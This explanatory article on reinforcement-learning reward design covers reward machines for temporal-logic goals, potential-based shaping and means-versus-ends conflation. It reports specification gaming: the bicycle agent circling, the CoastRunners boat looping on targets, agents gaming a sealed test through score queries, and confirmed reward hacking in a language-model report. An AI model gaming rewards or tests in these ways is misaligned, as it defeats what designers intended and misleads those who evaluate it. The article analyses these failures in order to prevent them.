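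Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward. They used an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will run.

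Another kind of failure involves states that the agent never reaches. Suppose the only acceptable policy turns left in state X and right in state Y, but the agent never reaches Y. No reward can rank this policy above one that turns left in both states. Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type of failure, although it has nothing to do with long-run averages. Under their definition it isn't a failure, because the two policies produce identical histories and so achieve any goal equally well.

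They also object to defining goals by behaviour in general, because they think intelligence should involve more computation than carrying out or restating a policy. If a goal is a list of acceptable policies, its author has already worked out what the agent should do.

This objection is convincing for unreachable states. If designers care what the robot would do in Y, they presumably think it might end up there, and should give that some probability. But the objection doesn't resolve the same-direction example. A designer can state that goal as a preference for histories in which the robot never changes direction, and still no Markov reward can express it unless the state includes the previous turn. Bowling and colleagues accept this, and trace such cases to the fifth axiom.

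### "Never" and "again and again"

Many endless goals are requirements on a whole run, such as "never enter the loading bay" or "keep returning to the charger". Engineers write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Requirements written in this logic belong to a broader class, the ω-regular requirements, which a machine with finitely many internal states can track over an endless run. The agent then tries to maximise the probability of meeting the requirement. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over finite histories, so their theorem does not directly cover these goals.

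A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. Any finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

The obvious reward for "visit A again and again, forever" is 1 per visit, but it can favour a plan that might fail over one that is certain to succeed. Suppose plan X visits A every tenth step without fail. Plan Y has a 50% chance of reaching a place where the agent visits A at every step, and otherwise never visits A.

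| Plan | Probability of visiting A forever | Average visits per step |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Plan X is more likely to meet the requirement, but plan Y has five times the average reward of plan X. The reward depends on how often the agent visits A, while the requirement is only that the visits never stop. The conflict also depends on the agent being unable to leave the bad place. If it could leave and try again, it could meet the requirement with certainty whichever way it started.

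Discounting can also make an agent favor reaching such goals early over reaching them with certainty. Suppose an agent has to reach an exit eventually. One route has a 1% chance of reaching it at each step, so the agent is certain to get there in the end. The other gets there immediately with probability 0.7 and otherwise traps the agent forever. With a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 0.99, the first route is worth 0.50 and the second 0.70, so the agent prefers the second. A γ closer to 1 would fix this case, but here too no single γ is safe for every task. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) cites an earlier proof that no general translation into discounted reward preserves the best policies.

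### Rewards with memory

The 2024 paper proves that average reward can express all of these requirements, but only if the reward has a memory. To show why memory is necessary, it uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay on the road or go to the station and come back. Any successful policy eventually stays on the road forever, so its average reward equals the reward for staying on the road. A policy that never visits the station has the same average, because a single visit, like a one-off loss, doesn't affect a long-run average. No memoryless (Markov) reward can therefore make only the successful policies best.

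A reward machine solves this. It has a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them as the agent acts, and a reward that can depend on the internal state. For the petrol station, the machine tracks whether the agent has visited zero times, once, or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The best policy then visits once and gets an average reward of 1. A "never" requirement needs less memory. If the machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards, a policy's average reward equals the probability that no violation ever occurs.

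The general construction has four steps:

1. Build an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that follows the run and keeps track of the requirement.
2. Combine the automaton's state with the task's state, so that whether a run meets the requirement depends only on which combined states the agent visits infinitely often.
3. Find closed loops in this larger task. A loop is a set of combined states with one chosen action in each. An agent that sticks to these actions never leaves the set, keeps returning to every state in it, and so meets the requirement.
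4. Pay 1 for every step the agent spends in a loop. If it ever departs from a chosen action there, pay 0 from then on.

The chosen actions matter because an agent can stay inside a good set of states without doing anything useful. Suppose the set contains A and a neighboring state, where the agent can either wait or go to A and come back. If it always waits, it stays in the set but never reaches A.

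In the example with two plans, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step for any loop that includes A, whether the agent visits A every step or every tenth step. Plan X now averages 1 and plan Y averages 0.5, which are their probabilities of meeting the requirement. In general, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of success, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. So if a policy's average reward is within 0.05 of the best achievable average, its probability of success is within 0.05 of the best achievable probability.

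This version assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, the machine has to record every transition that has occurred and recompute the loops whenever a new transition appears. A new transition can also restart rewards that had stopped. The number of internal states the machine needs then grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. With 20 possible transitions, there are about a million possible records.

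The paper also shows that an agent can learn the best policy by solving a series of discounted problems, where problem k has discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k and an allowed error of 1/k. From some point on, every successful solution is also optimal for average reward. But no one can tell when the agent has reached that point, and no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a fixed time if the probabilities are unknown.

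### A method that learns without resets

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* uses a much smaller machine for a narrower class of goals, called absolute liveness properties. If a run satisfies such a property, it still does after any finite history is added to its start. "Visit A again and again" qualifies because early failures don't matter.

The method also assumes that the task is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is then either 0 or 1, because the agent can always leave a bad state. This rules out the conflict between plans X and Y, so the machine can simply give a reward of 1 whenever the automaton registers progress.

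The automaton may be unable to go back even if the robot can. If the requirement is "eventually stay in the zone forever, or eventually stay out of it forever", the automaton may commit to one option and be unable to switch. Average-reward algorithms such as Differential Q-learning lose their guarantee in that case. The researchers therefore let the agent reset the automaton, but not the robot, for a penalty. Finitely many resets don't prevent success, because they only add a finite history before a successful run.

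The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose every policy that keeps resetting does so in at least one step in 50. A penalty of 50 is then enough, because the average reward for such a policy is at most 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, while a policy that never resets earns at least 0. The designer usually doesn't know in advance how often these policies reset. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough on eight of ten tasks, but one task used 150.

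The researchers compared their method with two older ones that translate the requirement into discounted reward. Without resetting the robot, they tried 200 random parameter settings per method on each task and trained each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no setting worked for the older methods, while on every task some settings of the new method produced a policy certain to meet the requirement. The researchers then tuned every method by hand and let only the older ones reset the robot. The new method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and the slowest on three. It is therefore competitive even without resets, though the largest task had only 2,592 states.

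### Putting a requirement above a reward

A designer may want the agent to meet a requirement first and earn as much as possible second. This strict priority is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then by second. Because the priority is strict, it violates continuity, and no single reward expresses it exactly in every case.

In an example from the same paper, an agent earns 1 per step for staying in one place and nothing for going to A and back, but it must visit A infinitely often. The round trip takes two steps, so an agent that stays for k steps between visits averages k/(k + 2) per step. Staying for 198 steps gives 0.99, and longer stays give more, so no fixed k is best. An agent that makes each stay longer than the last averages exactly 1 in the long run and still visits A infinitely often.

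To approximate this ordering, the researchers add a switch to the reward machine. The agent normally earns the ordinary reward, but at each step there is a small chance that the switch turns on. The agent then earns less until it makes progress on the requirement. If this chance is low enough and the penalty for avoiding the task by resetting is high enough, the best policy meets the requirement with the highest possible probability and earns almost the highest reward compatible with it. In seven small tests, the learned policies met the requirement with probability 1. They averaged 0.999 on the example above and between −0.100 and 0.004 on the other six tasks, where the best possible average is 0. (The small positive values presumably come from measuring over finite runs.)

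These policies do what the designer specified, which may not be what the designer wants. If A is a maintenance bay, the exact optimum is to let the time between visits grow without limit.

### Checking a requirement that never comes due

An overseer can't catch this by inspecting the record, because no finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated. Even if the robot hasn't visited the maintenance bay for a year, it could still meet the requirement by starting tomorrow and returning forever.

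An overseer can check a substitute with a time limit, such as "visit the bay at least once in every 1,000 steps". This is a safety property, because a single gap of 1,000 steps proves a violation. A reward machine can enforce it by counting the steps since the last visit. But the designer has to choose the time limit, and the substitute is a different goal. The robot with ever-longer gaps between visits meets the original requirement but eventually violates the substitute.

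Requiring that the robot never miss a deadline can also be too strict. If bad luck makes it miss 1 deadline in 1,000 however well it behaves, its chance of a perfect record is 37% after 1,000 deadlines and about 0.005% after 10,000. Over an endless run, every policy with such a risk has zero probability of a perfect record, so the requirement can't rank them. A fixed penalty for each missed deadline ranks them by the long-run share of deadlines they miss.

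## Rewarding progress in a direction

An agent that earns a reward only when it reaches the maintenance bay learns nothing about the route until it happens to get there. A walker told to go as far as possible never arrives anywhere, so it doesn't even have a rare success to learn from. In both cases, designers often reward each step of progress instead. They attach a number Φ(s), called a potential function, to every state s to measure how far along the agent is. The agent then earns the change in that number:

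progress reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ could be minus the distance to the bay or, for the walker, the distance covered so far. The formula is the same for both tasks, but the reward only helps the agent find the bay, whereas maximizing it is the walker's goal.

### What the changes add up to

Over three steps, the agent earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the sum telescopes. After n steps the total is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

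Suppose the robot is never more than 100 metres from the bay, so that Φ stays between −100 and 0. The total progress reward can then never exceed 100, so its average over 10,000 steps is at most 0.01. As the run gets longer, the average tends to zero. A progress reward with a bounded Φ therefore doesn't change the gain of any policy, so the policy with the highest gain stays the same.

The added reward changes how soon the agent finds out about its mistakes. In the earlier machine example, skipping maintenance earned 2 more immediately but made a breakdown more likely. Suppose we set Φ to the differential values under constant maintenance, which are 0 for the working machine and −26.67 for the broken one. Maintaining now earns 8 + 0.05 × (−26.67) = 6.67 on average, and skipping earns 10 + 0.2 × (−26.67) = 4.67. Skipping is now worse by 2 in average reward on the next step, so the agent doesn't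 have to learn how much reward a breakdown loses. A designer who knew these values exactly wouldn't need the agent to learn, but a rough guess can still help.

The hint can affect ties, though. Suppose two policies have the same gain, but one settles where Φ is 50 higher on average. The hint permanently raises that policy's running total by 50 relative to the other's, so its bias also rises by 50 relative to the other's. This could reverse a choice that depends on a one-off loss.

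If Φ is the distance walked, it has no upper bound. The total progress reward is the distance covered, and the average reward per step is the walker's speed. This works if the designer wants speed, but it is dangerous if progress is only meant as a hint towards another goal. Suppose a survey robot earns 5 for each rock sample, and the designer adds 1 per metre travelled east because the best sites lie that way. A robot that stays at a good site and takes a sample every four steps averages 1.25 per step, while one that walks east at 2 metres per step and never takes a sample averages 2.

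Φ has to grow in proportion to time for this to happen. If Φ is the logarithm of the distance walked, it has no upper limit, but a walker that covers a metre per step has earned only about 14 after a million steps, and the average still tends to zero. (The logarithm of compounding wealth is different, because it grows by a steady amount per round.)

A programmer can easily turn a bounded Φ into an unbounded one by accident. Suppose a robot patrols a circular track with stations numbered 0 to 9, and Φ is the station number. Moving from 9 to 0 should give a reward of −9, so that the rewards over a full lap sum to zero. If the programmer instead gives a reward of 1 for every clockwise move, including the move from 9 to 0, each lap yields 10 and circling forever averages 1 per step.

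### The discounted version and the missing γ

In a discounted task, the plain difference no longer telescopes, because the two copies of each Φ arrive one step apart and have different weights. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the right correction is to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The optimal policies are then exactly the same as before. To see why, we can write out the discounted sum of F:

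[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on cancel, and the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. Every policy's value from state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this also means nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

The theorem also covers undiscounted tasks (γ = 1), but only if every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, which excludes continuing tasks. Φ must be zero at terminal states for the values to fall by exactly Φ(s).

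According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues showed that this is the only kind of addition to the reward that preserves the optimal policies however the environment behaves, though other kinds may be harmless in a particular task. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that this is still true when the designer has certain types of knowledge about the environment.

Leaving out γ has a specific effect:

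Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest pays the agent at every step for being where Φ is high.

For example, suppose a courier robot works 200 metres from its depot, and Φ is its distance from the depot. Delivering a parcel at the customer's door earns 10 and sends the robot straight back to the depot, where Φ is 0. It then takes 20 steps to bring the next parcel to the door. It can also just wait at the door, which earns nothing in the original task. With γ = 0.99, the values from the door are:

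| Reward | Wait forever | Keep delivering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 52.6 | Deliver |
| With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added | −200 | −147.4 | Deliver |
| With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added | 0 | −51.1 | Wait |

In the last row, the robot loses 200 in progress reward with each delivery. It earns the 200 back on the next trip, but discounting reduces that to about 180, and the 10 for the parcel doesn't make up the missing 20. The robot therefore stops at the door and never delivers. If the robot maximises average reward instead, the plain difference is correct. Each cycle then earns 10 − 200 + 200 = 10 over 21 steps, or 0.48 per step, compared with 0 for waiting.

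The correction would be a mistake if progress is the goal itself. Suppose a walker's only reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the distance covered. At 1,000 metres with γ = 0.99, its discounted total is −1,000 whether it walks or stands still, so it has no reason to walk. Walking another metre earns −9.01 and standing still earns −10, but the extra metre lowers the reward for every later step, which cancels the difference. A designer who wants it to walk has to use the uncorrected difference and accept that the reward now expresses a goal.

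In practice, people often leave out the correction. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that rewards for stepwise improvement don't telescope exactly under discounting and gives the corrected form as an alternative. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write extra rewards for reinforcement learning tasks without requiring the correction, and they say the resulting rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

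### The average-reward version

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, extended the theorem to average reward. Their potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state, so a designer can mark an action as promising. On each step, the agent also earns

Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

where a* is the best action in s′ in the original task. When the agent follows the best policy, a* is the action it takes next, so the sum telescopes and the policy's gain stays the same. If Q*(s, a) is the original differential value of an action, its value with the extra reward is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

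Before choosing an action, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's learned value. Suppose turning left is worth 10 and turning right 9, and the designer has given left a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. The agent learns values of 7 and 9, which would make it turn right. Adding the potentials back gives 10 and 9, so it turns left. If Φ depends only on the state, this step is unnecessary, because every action in a state loses the same amount.

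The theorem assumes that the best gain is the same from every state and that there are finitely many states and actions, which keeps Φ bounded. A walker on an endless line violates the second assumption if its position is part of the state. The agent doesn't know a* in advance, so it has to use its current estimate, and the theorem doesn't prove that learning with this estimate converges. The paper calls the solution to its equation unique, but adding a constant to every value gives another solution without changing which action is best.

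Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cleaning robot, with the hint that it should always stay in the kitchen. They compared this robot with one that had no hint and one that used "shielding", which blocks any action that would break the rule. When dirt appeared only in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the start and the robot with the hint soon caught up. Both learned much faster than the robot without either. When dirt also appeared in the corridor, the robot with the hint learned to sweep there too, while the shielded robot never discovered that dirt.

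### Does it help agents learn?

Potential-based rewards don't change which policy is best, but the agent may still not find it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary extra rewards on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally. Their main advantage was that they were much less sensitive to scaling, so they needed less tuning.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three ways of adding an exploration bonus without changing the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, none of them did better than the plain bonus, which can change the best policy. One of the three lets the agent collect bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the end, so it can't work in a task that never ends. The researchers' own method adjusts a bonus only when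 the bonus would otherwise change which action is best. This method doesn't need episodes and outperformed the plain bonus, but in practice it relies on the agent's estimates of its future rewards, which can be wrong.

The classical guarantee also assumes that Φ stays fixed. Many newer systems update Φ as the agent learns, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between update speed and learning stability as unresolved.

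Wang and colleagues found that extra rewards can help or hurt agents. In a small grid world with lava, agents succeeded in 64% of episodes without extra rewards and in 38% with rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt, though results varied widely between runs. In a larger grid world with a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time with rewards that the model revised based on training results. One of the two most common faults in the rewards was "reward flooding", in which an agent can keep collecting bonuses without completing the task.

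### Paying for advance but not charging for retreat

A simple way to create this fault is to reward steps forward and ignore steps back. An agent that alternates between the two then receives a reward of 1 every two steps, a gain of 0.5, without making any net progress.

If an agent moves P metres forward and N metres backward, its net progress is P − N and the total distance it has moved is P + N. A reward that counts forward steps but doesn't penalize backward ones gives the agent P, which is the average of those two quantities. The designer is therefore rewarding movement in any direction as much as progress.

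On open ground, walking forward at a metre per step still earns more, at 1 per step. But if the ground ahead is so steep that each metre takes three steps, advancing earns only 0.33 per step, and the agent does better by going back and forth on the flat.

A designer can prevent this by penalizing retreat, which gives the signed progress reward from the start of this section, or by rewarding the agent only when Φ exceeds its previous maximum. The second reward also telescopes, so its total is the final maximum minus the starting value. It depends on the previous maximum as well as the current position, so it requires memory. The table compares the total rewards for 20 steps of one metre each.

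| Behaviour | Signed progress | Advance only | New records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Forward and back, 10 times | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Back 5, then forward 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Forward 10, then back 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As the last row shows, an agent rewarded for records keeps its reward for progress that it later loses. This is a problem if the designer wants a lasting improvement, but not if a single visit to a place is enough. For example, once a robot has set its record by tidying a warehouse, this reward gives it no incentive to keep the warehouse tidy.

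Rewarding records works better than rewarding signed progress when the agent has to go back before it can go forward. Suppose an agent at a wall must retreat L steps to find a way round, after which it can walk forward forever. With signed progress and discounting, it receives −1 per step for L steps and +1 per step after that, for a discounted total of (2γᴸ − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is negative once L reaches 69, so the agent does better to stay at the wall. If only records are rewarded, the retreat adds no negative reward and the agent eventually sets new records, so the detour is always worth taking. If the agent maximizes average reward instead, the detour is better under both schemes, because a finite retreat has no effect on long-run speed.

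### Bicycles, boats, runners and coins

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met these problems early, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they rewarded riding towards the goal but didn't punish riding away from it. Under this flawed reward, the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

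In Klassen's simplified version, reaching the goal earns 100, every step loses 1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and back then gains 1 in total, so without discounting, repeating it forever earns more than reaching the goal. If a step back also loses 3, cancelling the bonus, the round trip loses 2 and the agent heads for the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away. A year later, Ng and colleagues traced such "bugs" to rewards that are not differences in a potential.

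The same fault appeared in CoastRunners, a boat racing game. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) puts its score about 20% above human players', even though the boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way.

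Here too, the reward was wrong. The score contained no direct reward for finishing, so correcting the points for targets would not have been enough. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling, but the designers would still have needed a reward for finishing quickly. DeepMind (2020) understates this fault by describing the points as a shaping reward (an extra reward added to guide learning) that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based.

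The goal for simulated runners is usually forward speed. Wang and colleagues describe the standard reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, as forward velocity plus a bonus for staying alive, minus a penalty for effort. In 2017, Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained several simulated bodies on obstacle courses with a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump and crouch without separate rewards for those skills. This reward was right for moving fast, but would be incomplete if the designer also cared how the runner moved.

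Some runners fail even with the right reward. In 2018, Google researcher Alex Irpan described a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah that learned to move forward on its back. Running upright would have earned it more reward, so the agent had settled on a poor solution. There is no reason to think it had learned a different goal.

Some levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog require the player to go back before going on. *Gotta Learn Fast*, a 2018 paper by Alex Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a benchmark built from the game's levels that rewarded agents mainly for horizontal progress towards the end of each level. An agent had to reach the end to earn the full reward, but it lost reward whenever it went back, even when it needed to. An agent acting 15 times a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would lose discounted reward overall from any retreat of 69 steps,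 which takes less than five seconds. For their own baseline agents, the researchers instead rewarded increases in the furthest point reached, so going back no longer reduced the agents' reward.

CoinRun differs from all of these because its reward didn't depend on direction. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this platform game, where the only reward was for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but the agents had learned the wrong goal because always going right had earned as much in training as looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

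The bicycle and boat agents needed a better reward, but signed progress or a potential function would not have helped the CoinRun agent, which needed more varied training.

### Progress on a sealed test

Progress can also mean improvement in the agent's knowledge. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting or compressing what it observes. This is meant to avoid the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors stays in front of a screen of random static because the static is always unpredictable. An agent rewarded for improvement should stop watching, since it can't get better at predicting noise.

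Mittal and Gupta (2026) claim in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* that such a reward resists gaming under certain conditions. The designer sets aside a fixed test that the agent can't change or inspect. After each update, the agent's reward is the decrease in its prediction error on this test, which is negative if the error rises. The total reward after T updates is E₀ − E_T, the initial error minus the error after those updates.

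This is the telescoping sum again, with Φ equal to minus the error. The agent's total reward can't exceed its improvement on the test, and it gains nothing by forgetting something and relearning it. But the error can't fall below some minimum, so the total reward is bounded and the average reward per step tends to zero. This reward can guide an agent in an endless task, but it can't be the task's long-run goal.

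A real test has a limited number of questions, so its result may differ from the true error. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward can overstate the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the run: Δ for the starting error and Δ for the final one. With 512 questions, 1,000 possible models and the maximum error of about 4.6 used in the experiments, a standard bound gives 2Δ ≈ 0.94 with 95% confidence. With a large neural network, the agent can reach so many models that this bound may be useless.

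Mittal and Gupta's experiments show what happens when a designer breaks the conditions:

| Broken condition | Apparent progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for improvement, ignore decline | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Measure on data the agent selects | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Let the agent train on a 24-question test | 2.39 | −1.50 |

Hiding the questions isn't enough if the agent can see its scores. In another experiment, an attacker got 8,000 scores from a 200-question test without seeing the questions. It overstated its progress by 3.24 on average, nearly twice the supposed limit of 1.64, and exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. The attacker had found models for which the assumed Δ was too small, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. Rounding the scores, or reporting only clear improvements, reduced the overstatement to zero. Testing on a fresh sample of the questions each time reduced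 it to 1.37, which is within the limit but still large.

The evidence that this reward improves learning is weaker. The experiment used it to select training material from 24 types of learnable puzzle and 8 types of pure noise. The material selected with this reward was noise 21.9% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a reward based on prediction error. But random choice would give 25%, and another curiosity method gave 17.9%. Final accuracy was 38.7% with this reward and 37.6% with random choice. The paper acknowledges that its lead in accuracy is narrow.

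The theorem is correct and useful, but "Goodhart-resistant" is too broad if readers take it to mean that the agent's goal is safe to optimise. The theorem limits false progress on the test, but, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge, it doesn't show that the test measures everything the designer cares about.

Sealing a test is also partly an engineering problem. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open language model for office work, describes a system that adds grading material only after the agent's process has closed. In an audit of 4,352 runs, its developers confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. They also found that some tasks required abilities the agent lacked, such as reading images, so the grading could reward made-up results as progress. Sealing wouldn't fix that, because the tasks were faulty.

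In an endless task, the designer may also need to replace the test as the world changes, and then the rewards no longer telescope. Suppose the designer alternates between tests A and B. While A is in use, the agent learns its material and earns 1. While B is in use, the agent forgets A without penalty, learns B and earns 1 again. It can repeat this forever without knowing both subjects at once. Scoring the agent on both tests throughout would prevent this, because the sum of the two errors is again a single fixed measure.

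## Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Suppose an agent can do a job that pays 100 and takes 50 steps, or go round a loop that pays 1 per step. The job comes up once every 200 steps, and an agent that wants the next one has to wait for it without earning anything. Over the first 50 steps, the job earns 100 and the loop earns 50. The loop catches up at step 100 and stays ahead from then on. In the long run it averages 1 per step, while the job averages 100/200 = 0.5. (The forced wait matters. If the agent could go round the loop between jobs, doing both would average 1.25.)

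In an endless task, a reward counts in proportion to how often the agent can collect it, so rewarding a means, such as getting close to the final goal, is risky. If the agent can collect that reward at every step but can reach the goal only occasionally, it can earn more from the means than from the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a small task in which this mistake leads the agent to the worst available policy.

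### A robot that keeps the parcel

Their task has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and two actions, "move" and "stay". For example, the agent could be a courier robot. In the common state, the robot waits for an order and earns 0. Each time it chooses "move", it has a probability ε of receiving an order and picking up the parcel. Holding the parcel is the instrumental goal and earns −1 per step. From there, "move" always leads to a delivery, which is the terminal goal and earns M. After a delivery, either action returns the robot to waiting. In the other two states, "stay" leaves the state unchanged.

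Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A robot that delivers every parcel spends 100 steps waiting on average, one step holding the parcel and one delivering it. It earns 19 over 102 steps, a gain of 0.19, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to pick up a parcel and hold it forever, which has a gain of −1.

Now suppose the designer uses a proxy reward that is correct except that it pays 1 for holding a parcel instead of −1.

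| Policy | True gain | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every parcel | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Keep the first parcel forever | −1 | 1 |
| Never accept an order | 0 | 0 |

The robot can deliver a parcel at most once every 102 steps, so the reward of 20 for a delivery adds only about 0.2 to its average reward per step. But it can hold a parcel at every step, so keeping the parcel has the higher proxy gain once the reward for holding it exceeds about 0.198. An error of 1.2 in a single reward, or 6% of the reward for a delivery, is therefore enough to turn the best policy into the worst.

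The problem gets worse when the robot looks further ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot holding a parcel delivers it, because keeping it is worth 10 and delivering every parcel is worth 20.4. With γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 40.6, so it keeps the parcel. The robot with γ = 0.9 does what the designer wants because it gives little weight to the long wait after a delivery.

### Mixing reward with value

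A designer might make this mistake because holding a parcel really is valuable, as it leads to a delivery. Its differential value is almost as high as that of the delivery itself:

| | Waiting | Holding a parcel | Delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Differential value (waiting set to 0) | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture of the first two rows. A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with the differential values V* of the best policy if

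c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy has the highest gain. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy pays the agent the full value of each state as if it were reward. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, and any β above about 0.06 makes this robot keep its parcel.

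Their first theorem covers much smaller degrees of conflation. For any minimum degree β\* above 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average of a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true gain of −1. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove this for M above 9/β\*² and ε below β\*/3. For β\* = 0.1, this means a reward above 900 and a chance below 1 in 30. These bounds are conservative, since the robot already fails with a reward of 20.

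The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however slight, there are versions of the task in which it is disastrous, but not that it is disastrous in all of them. For example, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.05 leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer who knew M and ε could work out how much error is safe, but someone who has to learn the reward from data usually doesn't know the task or the error well enough to do this.

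### Learning value from people's choices

Designers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The learning algorithm assumes that the person compares the total reward within each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, it takes the probability of choosing the first clip to be

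1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

It then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices.

When people choose between two clips of an agent's behavior, they may also consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will probably still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen to one in which that doesn't happen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore proposes a model in which people compare clips by their "bootstrapped return", which is the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it stops.

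The second theorem in the 2026 paper shows what the standard method learns from such a person. It assumes that the learned reward depends only on the state, that there are unlimited choices to learn from, and that each choice is between two single moves from the same state. The comparisons must also link every state to every other, directly or through a chain.

Suppose both moves start in s₀, and one leads to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The person and the algorithm then make different calculations:

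- The person compares r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so the choice depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′).
- The algorithm compares r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′). The starting state cancels again, so it attributes the choice to r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′).

To fit the choices, the algorithm must make these two differences equal. The learned reward is therefore the value function plus a constant, which completely conflates means with ends.

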